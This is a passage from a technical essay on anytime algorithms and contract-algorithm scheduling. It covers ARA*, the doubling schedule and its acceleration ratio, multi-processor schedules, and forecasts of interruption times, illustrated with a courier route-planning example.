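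The optimal planner took 11.2 seconds to plan a path for an outdoor rover, which couldn't move until the plan was finished. ARA* produced a somewhat worse plan in 0.56 seconds and improved it as the rover drove.

Someone has to choose the first ε and the size of each reduction. Likhachev and colleagues lowered ε by 0.02 at a time on the robot arm and found that small reductions worked better, because a large reduction can force the next pass to explore too many places. During a long pass, an agent that faces interruption goes a long time without improving its stored route.

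### Local search and random sampling

Local search starts with a complete answer and keeps changing it. *AOC-CBS* (2026), which is about planning collision-free paths for many robots, describes one such method, MAPF-LNS. A fast, rough planner produces the first set of paths. MAPF-LNS then repeatedly removes the paths of a few robots, plans them again, and keeps the result if the total cost has fallen. The design steps are all easy here because every accepted change produces another complete answer. The usual weakness of local search is getting stuck when no small change helps and a better answer would require a large one.

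Monte Carlo sampling estimates a quantity by averaging random trials, so it has an estimate as soon as the first trial ends. For a probability near one half, the typical error is 5 percentage points after 100 trials, 2.5 after 400 and 0.5 after 10,000. Halving the error takes four times as many trials, and the program can calculate its typical error from the number of trials it has run. The estimate improves only on average, and additional trials can sometimes move it further from the truth.

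Some sampling methods, such as Sequential Halving, need to know the number of trials in advance. To pick the best of several options, Sequential Halving divides its trials into rounds and drops the worse half of the options after each round. *Anytime Sequential Halving in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) presents an interruptible version, which performed about as well as the standard one in a test of how far the chosen option fell short of the best.

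### Comparisons of anytime searches

Published comparisons disagree about how much the details of ARA* matter. In *Anytime Heuristic Search*, Hansen and Zhou (2007) studied a simpler method that finds a first solution using an estimate inflated by ε, then keeps searching with the same ε. On five of eight problems from planning competitions, they found no significant difference between this method and ARA*, or between keeping ε fixed at 2 and lowering it gradually. They suggested that lowering ε may have helped in the robot experiments because its starting values were too high.

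Jordan Thayer and Wheeler Ruml of the University of New Hampshire then ran a broader test in *Anytime Heuristic Search: Frameworks and Algorithms* (2010). They compared three ways of carrying on after the first solution: continuing the search unchanged, restarting with a tighter bound, and repairing the earlier search as ARA* does. They combined each approach with several underlying search methods and used eight benchmarks, including sliding-tile puzzles, grid maps, robot navigation and travelling-salesman tours. They measured quality as the cost of the best known solution divided by the cost of the current one, or as zero when there was no solution, and summed it over 300 seconds.

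Dividing that sum by 300 gives the average quality at the moment of interruption, if an interruption is equally likely at any time in the five minutes. On one kind of grid map, with weighted A* as the underlying method, the average is 0.88 for continuing, 0.96 for restarting and 0.995 for repairing. Across the five underlying methods that Thayer and Ruml report for this map, repairing ranged from 0.87 to 0.995, and continuing from 0.04 to 0.93. Repairing was also the strongest overall. They attribute much of this to maps on which many paths lead to the same place, where a continuing search has to deal with each better path immediately, whereas a repairing search can postpone that work.

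These results don't settle which algorithm is best for an agent that may have only a second, because a search with no solution for the first three seconds loses at most 1% of its score over five minutes. Thayer and Ruml's curves show that the ranking can depend on the stopping time. Their improved version of window A* took longer than its rivals to find a first travelling-salesman tour but then overtook them on one of the two sets of tours. Thayer and Ruml conclude that the choice of algorithm should take the expected cut-off time into account.

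More than a decade later, Ruml's group questioned the best-first search that most of these methods share. A best-first search such as A* always explores the option that looks best anywhere on the map, so it can spend a long time in a dead end that seems close to the goal. In *Triangle Search*, Lemons, Ruml and colleagues (2023) proposed a method that keeps returning to earlier choices as it searches deeper. In each round, it explores one more option at every depth it has already reached and one option at a new depth. They compared it with three configurations of ARA* and with Anytime Explicit Estimation Search (AEES), which tries to minimise the time between solutions.

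| Benchmark | Result for triangle search |
|---|---|
| Sliding tiles on 4 × 4 and 5 × 5 boards | Best average quality at nearly all times |
| Rearranging 20 stacked blocks | Best coverage and quality at all times |
| Sorting 50 or 100 pancakes by flipping part of the stack | Mostly late with its first solutions, though these were good |
| Robot vacuuming a grid | Late with its first solutions, which were only sometimes better |

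In three of the four pancake tests, at least one configuration of ARA* had solved every problem before triangle search solved any. Lemons and colleagues call this delay a significant downside for users of an anytime algorithm. The estimates in the pancake puzzle are very accurate and the solutions are long, so revisiting early choices wastes time. Letting triangle search go 500 levels deeper in each round, instead of one, gave the best results on pancakes but barely helped in the vacuum robot problem.

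Later that year, the same group replaced the triangle with a rectangle, exploring the same number of options at every depth. *Rectangle Search* (Lemons, Ruml and colleagues, 2023) tested this version on seven benchmarks and added Complete Anytime Beam Search as a rival. With 500 new levels per round, rectangle search did clearly badly only on structured grid maps, while every other method was markedly worse than its rivals on at least two kinds of problem. On a map of many rooms, rectangle search wasted effort in the rooms near the start, whereas ARA* could leave a room and stop searching it. But in a single large room with exits close to the start, a best-first search had to fill the whole room before it tried an exit. The group chose the setting of 500 through preliminary tests, so the results may slightly overstate how well the method performs. Still, the explanation gives a useful rule,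 which is to revisit early choices when dead ends are deep and commit to them when dead ends are shallow.

Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues (2025), in *A-MHA*, a paper with a 2019 copyright line, combined ARA* with several estimates at once, some of which may be too high. On sliding-tile puzzles with 63 tiles, their method took 9.7 seconds on average to find its first solution and solved 88% of the puzzles, while ARA* took 19.0 seconds and solved 71%. With 48 tiles, ARA* found its first solution slightly faster but solved 75% of the puzzles, while their method solved all of them. These figures need some caution because the paper reports 50 puzzles of each size, and 75% of 50 is not a whole number.

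There is less evidence for problems closer to the courier's. *KAYROS* deals with routes for several vehicles when travel times depend on the hour and customers accept deliveries only at certain times. Its literature review found no earlier study that compared solvers on this problem by how their solutions improved over time. A table of final results doesn't show whether a solver found its solution in the first seconds or just before the time limit, but a solver interrupted halfway would have that solution ready only in the first case.

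### Late, worse and half-written answers

An interruptible algorithm has nothing to return if it is interrupted before it finds its first answer. If interruption times are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 seconds, an algorithm that takes one second to find a first answer will have none about 10% of the time, and one that takes five seconds will have none 39% of the time. Some methods take much longer. Thayer and Ruml tried branch and bound, which searches depth-first for a solution and then rules out anything that cannot beat it. It found no route within five minutes on grid maps that ordinary A* solved in less than two seconds.

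The remedy is to get the first answer from a different method, chosen only for its speed, and have the main search try to improve on it. MAPF-LNS does this for its robots. If even the fast method might fail, the program can store the default action as its first answer. This doesn't improve the result of an early stop, but it lets the agent act immediately, without first having to detect that it has no plan.

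Later answers can also be worse than earlier ones. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of promising options at each depth. Giving it more time usually means letting it keep more options, but Lemons and colleagues note that a wider beam sometimes returns a worse solution, because the added options can displace those that led to the better one. A program that runs successively wider beams and always reports the latest result can therefore give a worse answer after a longer run. Keeping the best solution found so far prevents this, as triangle search and rectangle search do.

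That remedy works because the length of a route is known exactly. When quality is only estimated, the answer with the highest score may just have been lucky. An option that won 3 of 3 random trials looks better than one that won 80 of 100, but there is much less evidence for it. The program should therefore replace its stored answer only if the difference in scores is larger than chance would explain. The problem is harder for language models whose accuracy falls with more thinking, because they often have no reliable score to show that an earlier answer was better.

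A half-written answer can be worse than either the old one or the new one. Suppose the stored route visits addresses A, B, C and D, and the planner finds that C, D, A, B is faster. It overwrites the old route one stop at a time. If the dispatcher calls when the planner has overwritten only two stops, the stored route reads C, D, C, D, so the courier visits two customers twice and leaves two without their parcels. Testing the old and new routes would not reveal the fault, because both are correct.

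The planner avoids this by writing the new route somewhere else and then switching the reference to it. The new copy should include everything the courier needs. ARA*, for example, recovers its route by tracing backward from the goal through the costs it has stored. If a program left that tracing until after the interruption, the agent would have to keep computing when it needs to act.

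## Turning a computation with a fixed running time into an interruptible one

Some programs can't be rebuilt to keep an answer ready, for example because they fill in a large table and read the answer off the last entry, or because the supplier won't release the code. If such a program accepts a time limit and fits its work to it, a simple wrapper can still make it interruptible. Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, proposed running the program repeatedly, doubling the time limit on each run. When the interruption comes, the agent uses the answer from the longest run that has finished.

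The wrapper needs a contract algorithm, so it doesn't help with a strictly fixed computation such as the courier's eight-second planner. Runs of one, two and four seconds would all end without a route, and the eight-second run would finish after 15 seconds instead of 8. A designer who starts from a fixed computation has to find faster versions of it first. *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (Greenwald and Zilberstein, 2003) gives two examples. A tree search's depth limit can be set to suit the deadline, and a planner that divides the world into cells can use larger cells when it has less time.

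### The doubling schedule

Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. They finish 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds after the start. The last column of the table shows the elapsed time divided by the length of the longest completed run.

| Interruption | Completed runs | Longest completed run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 3 s | 1 | 1 s | 3.00 |
| At 3 s | 1, 2 | 2 s | 1.50 |
| At 5 s | 1, 2 | 2 s | 2.50 |
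| Just before 7 s | 1, 2 | 2 s | 3.50 |
| At 7 s | 1, 2, 4 | 4 s | 1.75 |
| Just before 15 s | 1, 2, 4 | 4 s | 3.75 |
| At 15 s | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 s | 1.88 |
| Just before 31 s | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 8 s | 3.88 |

The worst time for an interruption is always just before a run finishes, because the agent has spent nearly all the time that run needs but doesn't yet have its result. Just before run *k* + 1 finishes, 2^(*k*+1) − 1 seconds have passed and the longest completed run is 2^(*k*−1) seconds long. The ratio is therefore 4 − 1/2^(*k*−1), which approaches 4 as *k* grows but never reaches it.

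The *acceleration ratio* of a schedule is the worst case of this ratio over all interruption times, and for doubling it is 4. Bernstein and colleagues explain this in terms of processor speed. On a processor four times as fast, the wrapped program would do at least as well at every interruption as the original program would on the old processor if the interruption time were known in advance.

The definition does not cover interruptions before the first run finishes, when the agent has only its default action. A shorter first run reduces this gap and delays later runs only slightly. For example, starting with runs of an eighth, a quarter and half a second delays every later run by seven eighths of a second, and the ratio stays below 4. Making the first run too short to give a usable answer has no benefit.

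### Why the runs double

Suppose each run is *b* times as long as the one before. The total length of the first *k* + 1 runs is (*b*^(*k*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1), and just before the last of them finishes, the longest completed run has length *b*^(*k*−1). As *k* grows, the ratio approaches

*b*²/(*b* − 1) = *b* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

The factor *b* arises because the unfinished run is *b* times as long as the last finished one. The factor *b*/(*b* − 1) accounts for the time spent on all the earlier runs. Increasing *b* reduces the number of earlier runs but loses more time on the unfinished one. The two factors are 1.5 and 3 when *b* = 1.5, and 3 and 1.5 when *b* = 3, so the ratio is 4.5 in both cases. Its minimum is 4, at *b* = 2, where the derivative of *b*²/(*b* − 1) is zero and both factors are 2.

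The exact value of *b* matters little, since anything between 1.5 and 3 keeps the ratio at or below 4.5, but the runs do need to grow by a constant factor. If they instead grow by a constant amount, lasting 1, 2, 3, 4 seconds and so on, the ratio reaches 16 just before the thirtieth run finishes and keeps rising. Too large a factor also raises the ratio. Iterative deepening in a game with ten moves per position multiplies the length of the search by about 10 at each depth, which gives a ratio of about 11.

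### Why no schedule on one processor can beat 4

Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved that a schedule whose lengths don't grow by a constant factor can't do better. The proof below is a single-processor version of the one that Bernstein and colleagues later gave for any number of processors.

Let *G*(*k*) be the total length of the first *k* runs. We can assume that every run is longer than all the earlier ones, since on a single processor a shorter run only wastes time. Just before run *k* + 1 finishes, the elapsed time is *G*(*k* + 1) and the longest completed run is run *k*, which has length *G*(*k*) − *G*(*k* − 1). A schedule with acceleration ratio *r* must therefore satisfy

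*G*(*k* + 1) ≤ *r*(*G*(*k*) − *G*(*k* − 1)).

Let *p* be the growth factor *G*(*k*)/*G*(*k* − 1), and let *p*′ be the next one, *G*(*k* + 1)/*G*(*k*). Dividing both sides by *G*(*k*) gives

*p*′ ≤ *r* − *r*/*p*.

So the growth factor falls by at least *p* + *r*/*p* − *r* from one run to the next. The sum *p* + *r*/*p* is smallest when *p* = √*r*, where it equals 2√*r*. The growth factor therefore falls by at least 2√*r* − *r* = √*r*(2 − √*r*), whatever the value of *p*.

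If *r* is below 4, the smallest possible fall is a fixed positive amount. The growth factor falls by at least that much with every run, so it must eventually drop below 1. That is impossible, because the total length of the runs would then have shrunk. When *r* is exactly 4, the smallest possible fall is zero, at *p* = 2. The total can then keep doubling forever, as it very nearly does in Russell and Zilberstein's schedule.

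A schedule that aims for a ratio of 3.5 works only for a limited time. If we make every run as long as the condition allows, the first six last 1, 2.5, 5.25, 9.6, 15.3 and 19.9 seconds, which add up to 53.6. The seventh has to finish by 3.5 × 19.9, or 69.7 seconds. That leaves it 16.1 seconds, less than the sixth run had, so it can't improve the answer. Until then the schedule keeps its ratio at 3.5, so an agent certain to be interrupted within 69 seconds can do better than 4. The bound of 4 applies when there is no limit on how late the interruption may come.

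The number 4 also appears in a search problem. Suppose a robot on a straight road has to find an object at an unknown distance to its left or right. It can walk one metre left and return, two metres right and return, four metres left and return, and keep doubling the distance. In the worst case, the object lies just beyond a point where the robot turned back, so the robot makes another, longer trip in the wrong direction before reaching it. The outward legs of these failed trips add up to as much as 4 times the distance to the object. Counting the returns and the final walk to the object, the robot covers up to 2 × 4 + 1 = 9 times that distance, and earlier research had shown that no strategy guarantees less. *Contract Algorithms and Robots on Rays* (Bernstein, Finkelstein and Zilberstein, 2003) showed that scheduling the robot's trips is formally equivalent to scheduling the fixed-time computations,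 including in versions with several robots and several roads.

### What a factor of four costs

The factor of four applies to running time, not to the quality of the answer. An agent interrupted at time *t* is guaranteed an answer at least as good as the contract algorithm would have given with a quarter of *t*. How much worse this could be than the algorithm's answer with all of *t* depends on its performance profile.

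Of two invented profiles, the steep one reaches quality 1 − e^(−*t*/2) after a contract of *t* seconds and gains almost nothing after ten seconds. The flat one reaches 1 − e^(−*t*/50) and is still improving after a minute.

| Interruption | Steep, time known | Steep, doubling | Flat, time known | Flat, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just before 3 s | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Just before 15 s | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
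| Just before 63 s | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.27 |

With the steep profile, doubling greatly reduces quality only when the interruption comes early. After a minute, the longest completed run is 16 seconds, which is long enough. With the flat profile, the agent gets about a third of the quality at each of these times, and the absolute loss grows. For Monte Carlo sampling, running for a quarter of the time doubles the typical error.

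Suppose the courier's contract planner runs for 1.25, 2.5, 5 and 10 seconds in turn. The two short runs give routes of 80 and 73 minutes, and the two longer runs give 66 and 61 minutes, as before. If the dispatcher calls at two, five or ten seconds, the courier leaves with a route of 80, 73 or 66 minutes, an average of 73. That is better than the fixed computation's 80 but about four minutes worse than the interruptible planner's average of just under 69. However, wrapping an existing planner saves the work of designing a new one.

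None of those three calls comes at a particularly bad moment. A call at 8.7 seconds, just before the five-second run finishes, would leave her with the 73-minute route. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms for Anytime Problem-Solving* (López-Ortiz, Angelopoulos and Hamel, 2014) calls the acceleration ratio extremely pessimistic because it assumes an adversary who interrupts just before a run finishes. Dispatchers don't usually know when a run will finish.

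They therefore also calculate the average ratio for an interruption at a random time. During each run of the doubling schedule, the ratio rises linearly from about 2 to about 4, so it averages about 3. The lowest average for any growth factor is 2.91, at *b* = 1 + √2 (about 2.41), but the worst case then rises to 4.12. The gain is so small that doubling remains a sensible choice even for someone who cares only about the average.

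### Saving work between runs

All these figures assume that each run starts from scratch. Greenwald and Zilberstein point out that this is a worst-case assumption. A program that has solved a coarse version of a problem can often start from that solution when it solves a finer version.

A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose each run can skip part of its work because of the run before, and that the time it saves is a fraction *f* of the previous run's nominal length. A run that would have taken *b*^*k* seconds then takes *b*^*k* − *fb*^(*k*−1), which is 1 − *f*/*b* times as long. The acceleration ratio becomes

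*b*(*b* − *f*)/(*b* − 1).

The ratio is smallest at *b* = 1 + √(1 − *f*), where it is (1 + √(1 − *f*))². With *f* = 0, this gives the familiar factor of 4 at *b* = 2. If each run can save half the length of the previous one, the ratio falls to 2.91 with *b* at about 1.71, and if it can save three quarters, the ratio falls to 2.25 with *b* = 1.5. The more work the program can reuse, the smaller the steps should be, because repeating the earlier runs takes less time. At *f* = 1, the ratio approaches 1 as the steps shrink, and the program is then an ordinary interruptible algorithm.

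Anytime Repairing A* benefits in this way because it carries path costs over from one pass to the next. But a program that can't save anything between runs still has the guarantee of 4, and the wrapper doesn't depend on how the program works.

The conversion requires the program to finish within its time limit. Bernstein and colleagues note that the running time of many algorithms depends on their settings in a fairly unpredictable way. For example, a depth-limited search may finish long before its worst-case time. Finishing early does no harm if the next run can start at once, but a run that exceeds its limit delays every later run, and the bound no longer holds.

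### More processors, more problems

A single processor has to finish one run before it starts the next, but with two processors, one can be partway through a long run while the other completes a shorter one. Bernstein and colleagues worked out the best schedule for *m* processors that all work on the same problem. The schedule assigns runs to the processors in rotation and makes each run (*m* + 1)^(1/*m*) times as long as the previous one.

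For two processors that factor is √3, or about 1.73. One processor does runs of 1, 3, 9 and 27 seconds, and the other does 1.7, 5.2 and 15.6 seconds. Just before the nine-second run finishes, 13 seconds have passed and the longest completed run is 5.2 seconds, so the ratio is 2.5. As the runs get longer, the worst-case ratio approaches 3√3/2, or 2.60, compared with 4 on one processor.

A single processor twice as fast would be better still, reducing the ratio to 2 when measured against the original processor. The contract algorithm can't use two processors at once, so a second processor helps only by keeping a more recent answer available. As the number of processors grows, the ratio approaches 1, because the agent can run contracts of many different lengths in parallel and nearly always has one that has just finished.

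More problems have the opposite effect. Suppose a medical system is working on several patients and a doctor may ask about any one of them at any time. For *n* problems and *m* processors, the best possible acceleration ratio is

(*n*/*m*) × ((*m* + *n*)/*n*)^((*m*+*n*)/*m*).

For two patients and one processor, the ratio is 2 × (3/2)³, or 6.75. The schedule alternates between the patients and makes each run 1.5 times as long as the last. One patient gets runs of 1, 2.25 and 5.1 seconds, and the other gets 1.5, 3.4 and 7.6. Giving each patient a separate doubling sequence, with runs of 1, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 4 seconds, would raise the ratio to 8.

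| | 1 problem | 2 problems | 10 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 processor | 4.00 | 6.75 | 28.5 |
| 2 processors | 2.60 | 4.00 | 14.9 |
| 10 processors | 1.40 | 1.72 | 4.00 |

The formula depends only on the number of problems per processor. For two patients and two processors it gives 4 again, which the system can achieve by giving each patient a processor and doubling the length of each successive run on both.

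Bernstein and colleagues found this schedule in 2003 but proved it best only among schedules that take the problems and processors in strict rotation and lengthen the runs on each problem. López-Ortiz and colleagues proved that no schedule of any kind does better. This is difficult to prove for several processors because a short run can still be useful when a longer run on the same problem is already under way. If one processor is busy with a 20-second run, another can start a five-second run on the same problem later and finish it sooner. The agent can then use the short run's result if the interruption comes after the short run ends but before the long one does. The proof takes an arbitrary schedule and swaps the problems' later runs wherever a neglected problem waits while a better-served one goes ahead. These swaps never raise the ratio, and they turn any schedule into one regular enough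 to analyse.

The ratio of 28.5 for ten problems comes from a harsh comparison with an imaginary rival that knows both when the doctor will call and which patient she will ask about, and spends all its time on that patient. No rival can do that if she wants an answer for every patient. In *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018) consider a rival that knows when she will call but must divide its time among all the problems. With ten problems on one processor, an equal division gives each a tenth of the time, and the ratio falls from 28.5 to 2.85.

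Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz also find that comparison unsatisfactory, because an equal division may do worse than the agent's own schedule on some of the problems. They prefer a measure called *deficiency*, which requires the rival to do at least as well as the agent on every problem. On one processor, this is the factor by which the longest completed runs for each problem could all be lengthened before they filled the time available. In the schedule for two patients, just before the 5.1-second run finishes, 13.2 seconds have passed and the longest completed runs are 2.25 and 3.4 seconds, so both could be 2.3 times as long. Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz give a schedule whose deficiency never exceeds 4, however many problems and processors there are.

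### When one step feeds the next

An interruption between diagnosis and treatment leaves no treatment, even if both steps are interruptible by themselves. Greenwald and Zilberstein work through a medical system of this kind, an example that goes back to Russell and Zilberstein, with straight-line profiles. After *x* minutes of diagnosis, the diagnosis is right with probability *q*₁ + α₁*x*. After *y* minutes of planning, the treatment works with probability *q*₂ + α₂*y*, provided that the diagnosis is right. The probability of a cure is the product of the two. With *t* minutes in total, one therefore has to maximise

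(*q*₁ + α₁*x*)(*q*₂ + α₂(*t* − *x*)).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*x* = *t*/2 + *q*₂/(2α₂) − *q*₁/(2α₁).

If the result is negative, the system should skip the diagnosis, and if it is greater than *t*, the system should skip the planning.

Suppose the system can guess the illness correctly 20% of the time without any examination, and each minute of diagnosis adds 10 percentage points. Without planning there is no treatment, and each minute of planning adds 10 points to the treatment's chance of success. The formula then becomes *x* = *t*/2 − 1. With a 16-minute contract, the system spends 7 minutes on diagnosis and 9 on planning the treatment. The diagnosis is then 90% likely to be correct and the treatment 90% likely to succeed, so the patient has an 81% chance of a cure. If the system is interrupted during the first seven minutes, it has no treatment to offer.

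Applying the doubling schedule to the whole chain solves this problem. The system runs diagnosis and treatment in one minute, then again in two minutes, then in four, deciding again each round how to split the time between them.

| Round | Diagnosis | Treatment | Finished after | Chance of a cure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 0 min | 1 min | 1 min | 2% |
| 2 min | 0 min | 2 min | 3 min | 4% |
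| 4 min | 1 min | 3 min | 7 min | 9% |
| 8 min | 3 min | 5 min | 15 min | 25% |
| 16 min | 7 min | 9 min | 31 min | 81% |

In the two shortest rounds the system treats the likeliest illness. If someone interrupts it after six minutes, the patient has a 4% chance of a cure, whereas the single 16-minute contract would have left none. But just before 15 minutes the system still has only a treatment with a 9% chance of a cure, while a single contract set for that time would have reached 72%. Because the two probabilities multiply, the chance of a cure rises slowly at first and then faster and faster, and doubling loses most on profiles of this kind.

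Two refinements recover some of the loss. If the treatment planner is itself interruptible, the system can use the treatment it is working on as soon as that beats the stored one. In the eight-minute round, the diagnosis is finished 10 minutes after the start and is right half the time. After another 1.8 minutes of planning, the new treatment passes the stored one's 9%, and by minute 13 it reaches 15%.

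The system can also continue the previous round's diagnosis instead of repeating it. The eight-minute round then needs only two new minutes of diagnosis, the 16-minute round needs four, and the 81% treatment is ready after 27 minutes rather than 31. The treatment plan is harder to reuse because it was made for a less certain diagnosis, which may have changed. The system can't turn a finished eight-minute plan into the best 16-minute plan just by continuing it, which is why a chain of interruptible parts is generally a contract algorithm.

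### Dividing time among many steps

A real system may have dozens of parts. Zilberstein describes a speech recogniser that classifies the speaker's sex and accent, proposes several things the speaker may have said, and then checks which of them make linguistic sense. Each part needs a *conditional performance profile*, which gives the quality of its output as a function of its running time and the quality of its input. Giving the early parts more time improves the input to the later parts but leaves the later parts less time to run.

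Zilberstein solves this by working out the divisions in advance, a process he calls compilation. For each total running time, a compiler finds and stores the best division, so the agent only has to look it up. An agent on a doubling schedule needs few entries. In the medical example, five are enough for the first half hour.

There are over four trillion ways to divide 100 time slices among ten parts. Zilberstein proved that finding the best division is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every large system. He therefore uses local compilation, which combines a part with its immediate inputs, finds the best division for that small group, and then treats the group as a single part. For a chain of ten parts whose qualities multiply, this takes nine combinations and about 46,000 comparisons in total.

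Zilberstein shows that the local method finds the best overall division under three conditions, and that its work then grows only in proportion to the size of the system:

- No part's output goes to more than one other part.
- Better input never makes a part's output worse.
- No part has more than a fixed number of inputs.

Systems often don't meet the first condition. If the diagnosis and the choice of dose both use the same blood analysis, the system needs to run that analysis only once, but a method that handles the two branches separately would set aside time for it twice. Zilberstein developed approximate methods for such cases, which run quickly but may not find the best division of time.

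Compilation can also go wrong if it uses only averages. Greenwald and Zilberstein warn that the expected quality of a whole system doesn't generally follow from the expected qualities of its parts. Suppose that a diagnosis has a quality of 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and that a treatment works only if its quality is at least 0.7. A compiler that used only the average quality, 0.5, would calculate that the treatment never works, but it works half the time. The compiler needs the whole distribution of qualities to get this right.

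## Using what is known about when the interruption will come

The doubling schedule uses no information about when the interruption will come, but an agent often has some. Angelopoulos and Kamali (2020), in *Contract Scheduling With Predictions*, give the example of a medical diagnostic system that doctors are likely to consult before a scheduled operation.

Suppose the interruption is forecast to come after 126 seconds. A single contract run of 126 seconds is ideal if the forecast is right, but it leaves the agent with nothing if the interruption comes a second early. The plain doubling schedule of 1, 2, 4 seconds and so on is safe but badly timed. It finishes its 32-second run after 63 seconds and its 64-second run after 127, so at 126 seconds the longest completed run is 32 seconds and the ratio is 126/32, or about 3.94.

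Multiplying the length of every run by 126/127 solves the problem. The seventh run then lasts 63.5 seconds and finishes at 126, which gives a ratio of 1.98. Because all the runs and finishing times shrink by the same factor, the ratio still never exceeds 4. For a forecast of 100 seconds, the factor would be 100/127, and the seventh run would last 50.4 seconds and finish just in time.

### A known distribution

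If an agent knows the probability of each interruption time, it can choose the schedule with the highest expected quality. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing showed how to use these probabilities to find the best sequence of contract runs.

Suppose again that the dispatcher is equally likely to call at two, five or ten seconds. The courier's planner gains nothing by finishing a run at any other time, so only four schedules are worth considering. The table compares these four with the doubling schedule, using invented route times for the two-, three- and eight-second runs.

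| Lengths of runs | Call at 2 s | Call at 5 s | Call at 10 s | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 5 s | 75 min | 71 min | 66 min | 70.7 min |
| 2 and 8 s | 75 min | 75 min | 63 min | 71.0 min |
| 5 and 5 s | 90 min | 66 min | 66 min | 74.0 min |
| 10 s | 90 min | 90 min | 61 min | 80.3 min |
| Doubling from 1.25 s | 80 min | 73 min | 66 min | 73.0 min |

With more possible times, the planner can work backward instead of listing every schedule. If nobody has called by five seconds, the call will come at ten, so the planner should start a five-second run. If nobody has called by two seconds, it can compare a three-second run followed by a five-second run (an average of 68.5 minutes) with a single eight-second run (69 minutes). This is a *Markov decision process*, a series of choices in which the best next step depends only on the current state, here the elapsed time and the best route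 so far.

The best schedule saves the courier more than two minutes compared with doubling, but it depends entirely on the distribution. If the dispatcher calls after 1.9 seconds, the courier has no route, whereas the doubling schedule would have given her the 80-minute one. Angelopoulos and Kamali likewise criticise this approach for optimising the average for an assumed distribution while guaranteeing nothing in the worst case.

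### A grace period

Sometimes the agent is allowed to finish what it is doing after the interruption. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms with Soft Deadlines* (Angelopoulos, López-Ortiz and Hamel, 2008) studies schedules for this situation. In the example, if the interruption came at 126 seconds, one more second would be enough for the plain schedule to complete its 64-second run.

A grace period lowers the doubling schedule's worst-case ratio. Suppose the agent may continue after the interruption for a fraction *c* of the time that has already passed. The worst interruption then comes just too early for the current run to finish within the grace period. If we still measure the ratio at the moment of interruption, the worst case falls by a factor of 1 + *c*. With a grace period of a quarter of the elapsed time, it falls from 4 to 3.2.

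A fixed grace period helps less over time. A two-second grace period lowers the worst ratio from 3.75 to 3.25 before the eight-second run finishes, but only from 3.97 to 3.91 before the 64-second run finishes.

If the agent learns the length of the grace period when the interruption comes, it can start a new contract run that fits within it. Once the grace period exceeds a third of the elapsed time, this new run alone guarantees a ratio below 3, which is better than the agent can guarantee by finishing the current run. The agent still needs its last completed answer in case the grace period is shorter than promised.

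### One uncertain forecast

A forecast of a single time includes no probabilities, and it may be wrong by any amount. Angelopoulos and Kamali ask for a guarantee that holds if the forecast is exactly right, which they call *consistency*, and another that holds however wrong it is, which they call *robustness*.

If each run is *b* times as long as the one before, the worst-case ratio is still *b*²/(*b* − 1). But if a run finishes at the predicted time and the prediction is right, the ratio is about *b*/(*b* − 1), which falls as *b* grows.

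| Growth factor | Run finishing at 126 s | Ratio at 126 s | Longest run completed just before | Worst ratio at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63.5 s | 1.98 | 31.7 s | 4.0 |
| 3 | 84.3 s | 1.49 | 28.1 s | 4.5 |
| 4 | 94.9 s | 1.33 | 23.7 s | 5.3 |
| 10 | 113.5 s | 1.11 | 11.4 s | 11.1 |

Angelopoulos and Kamali proved that these trade-offs are the best possible. No schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 can guarantee a ratio below 2 when the forecast is right, and none with a worst-case ratio of 4.5 can guarantee one below 1.5.

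Tripling is attractive if the forecast is often exactly right. Suppose the interruption comes either at 126 seconds, as forecast, or just before. The tripling schedule completes a longer run on average than the doubling schedule if the forecast is right more than about 15% of the time.

Few forecasts are exactly right, and an interruption that comes earlier than predicted does far more damage than one that comes later. If the interruption comes 13 seconds late, the ratio of the rescaled doubling schedule rises only from 1.98 to 2.19. The ratio rises to almost 4 if the interruption comes a tenth of a second early, because the 63.5-second run is unfinished. A larger error can do less harm than a small one. An interruption at 63 seconds, half the predicted time, comes just after a run has finished and gives a ratio of about 2.

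The remedy is to finish the long run a little before the predicted time. The table shows the longest completed run for four plans, the last of which leaves a 10% buffer.

| Interruption | One run of 126 s | Plain doubling | Doubling aimed at 126 s | Doubling aimed at 113.4 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 s | nothing | 32 s | 31.7 s | 28.6 s |
| 120 s | nothing | 32 s | 31.7 s | 57.1 s |
| 126 s | 126 s | 32 s | 63.5 s | 57.1 s |
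| 139 s | 126 s | 64 s | 63.5 s | 57.1 s |

The buffer makes the long run 10% shorter, but the run then finishes at 113.4 seconds, so its result is available for any interruption from that point on. If the forecast is never wrong by more than a fraction *H*, a buffer of that size keeps the ratio to at most 2(1 + *H*)/(1 − *H*) for every interruption within the range. For *H* = 10%, this is 2.44. Angelopoulos and Kamali showed that no schedule with a worst-case ratio of 4 can improve on this bound when *H* is below about 10%.

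The bound reaches 4 when *H* is one third, and a vaguer forecast can't improve the guarantee. With *H* at one third, a forecast of 126 seconds gives a range of 84 to 168 seconds. Since the finishing times of a doubling schedule are about a factor of two apart, any wider range must contain one of them, and the interruption could come just before it.

The buffer is hard to choose without knowing how wrong the forecast may be. In simulations with errors of at most 10%, Angelopoulos and Kamali obtained an average ratio of about 2.23 with a 10% buffer. The ratio rose to 2.41 with a 5% buffer, 2.49 with a 20% buffer and 2.85 with a 30% buffer. The result for the 30% buffer is barely better than the average of about 3 for a doubling schedule stopped at a random time.

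### Yes-or-no forecasts

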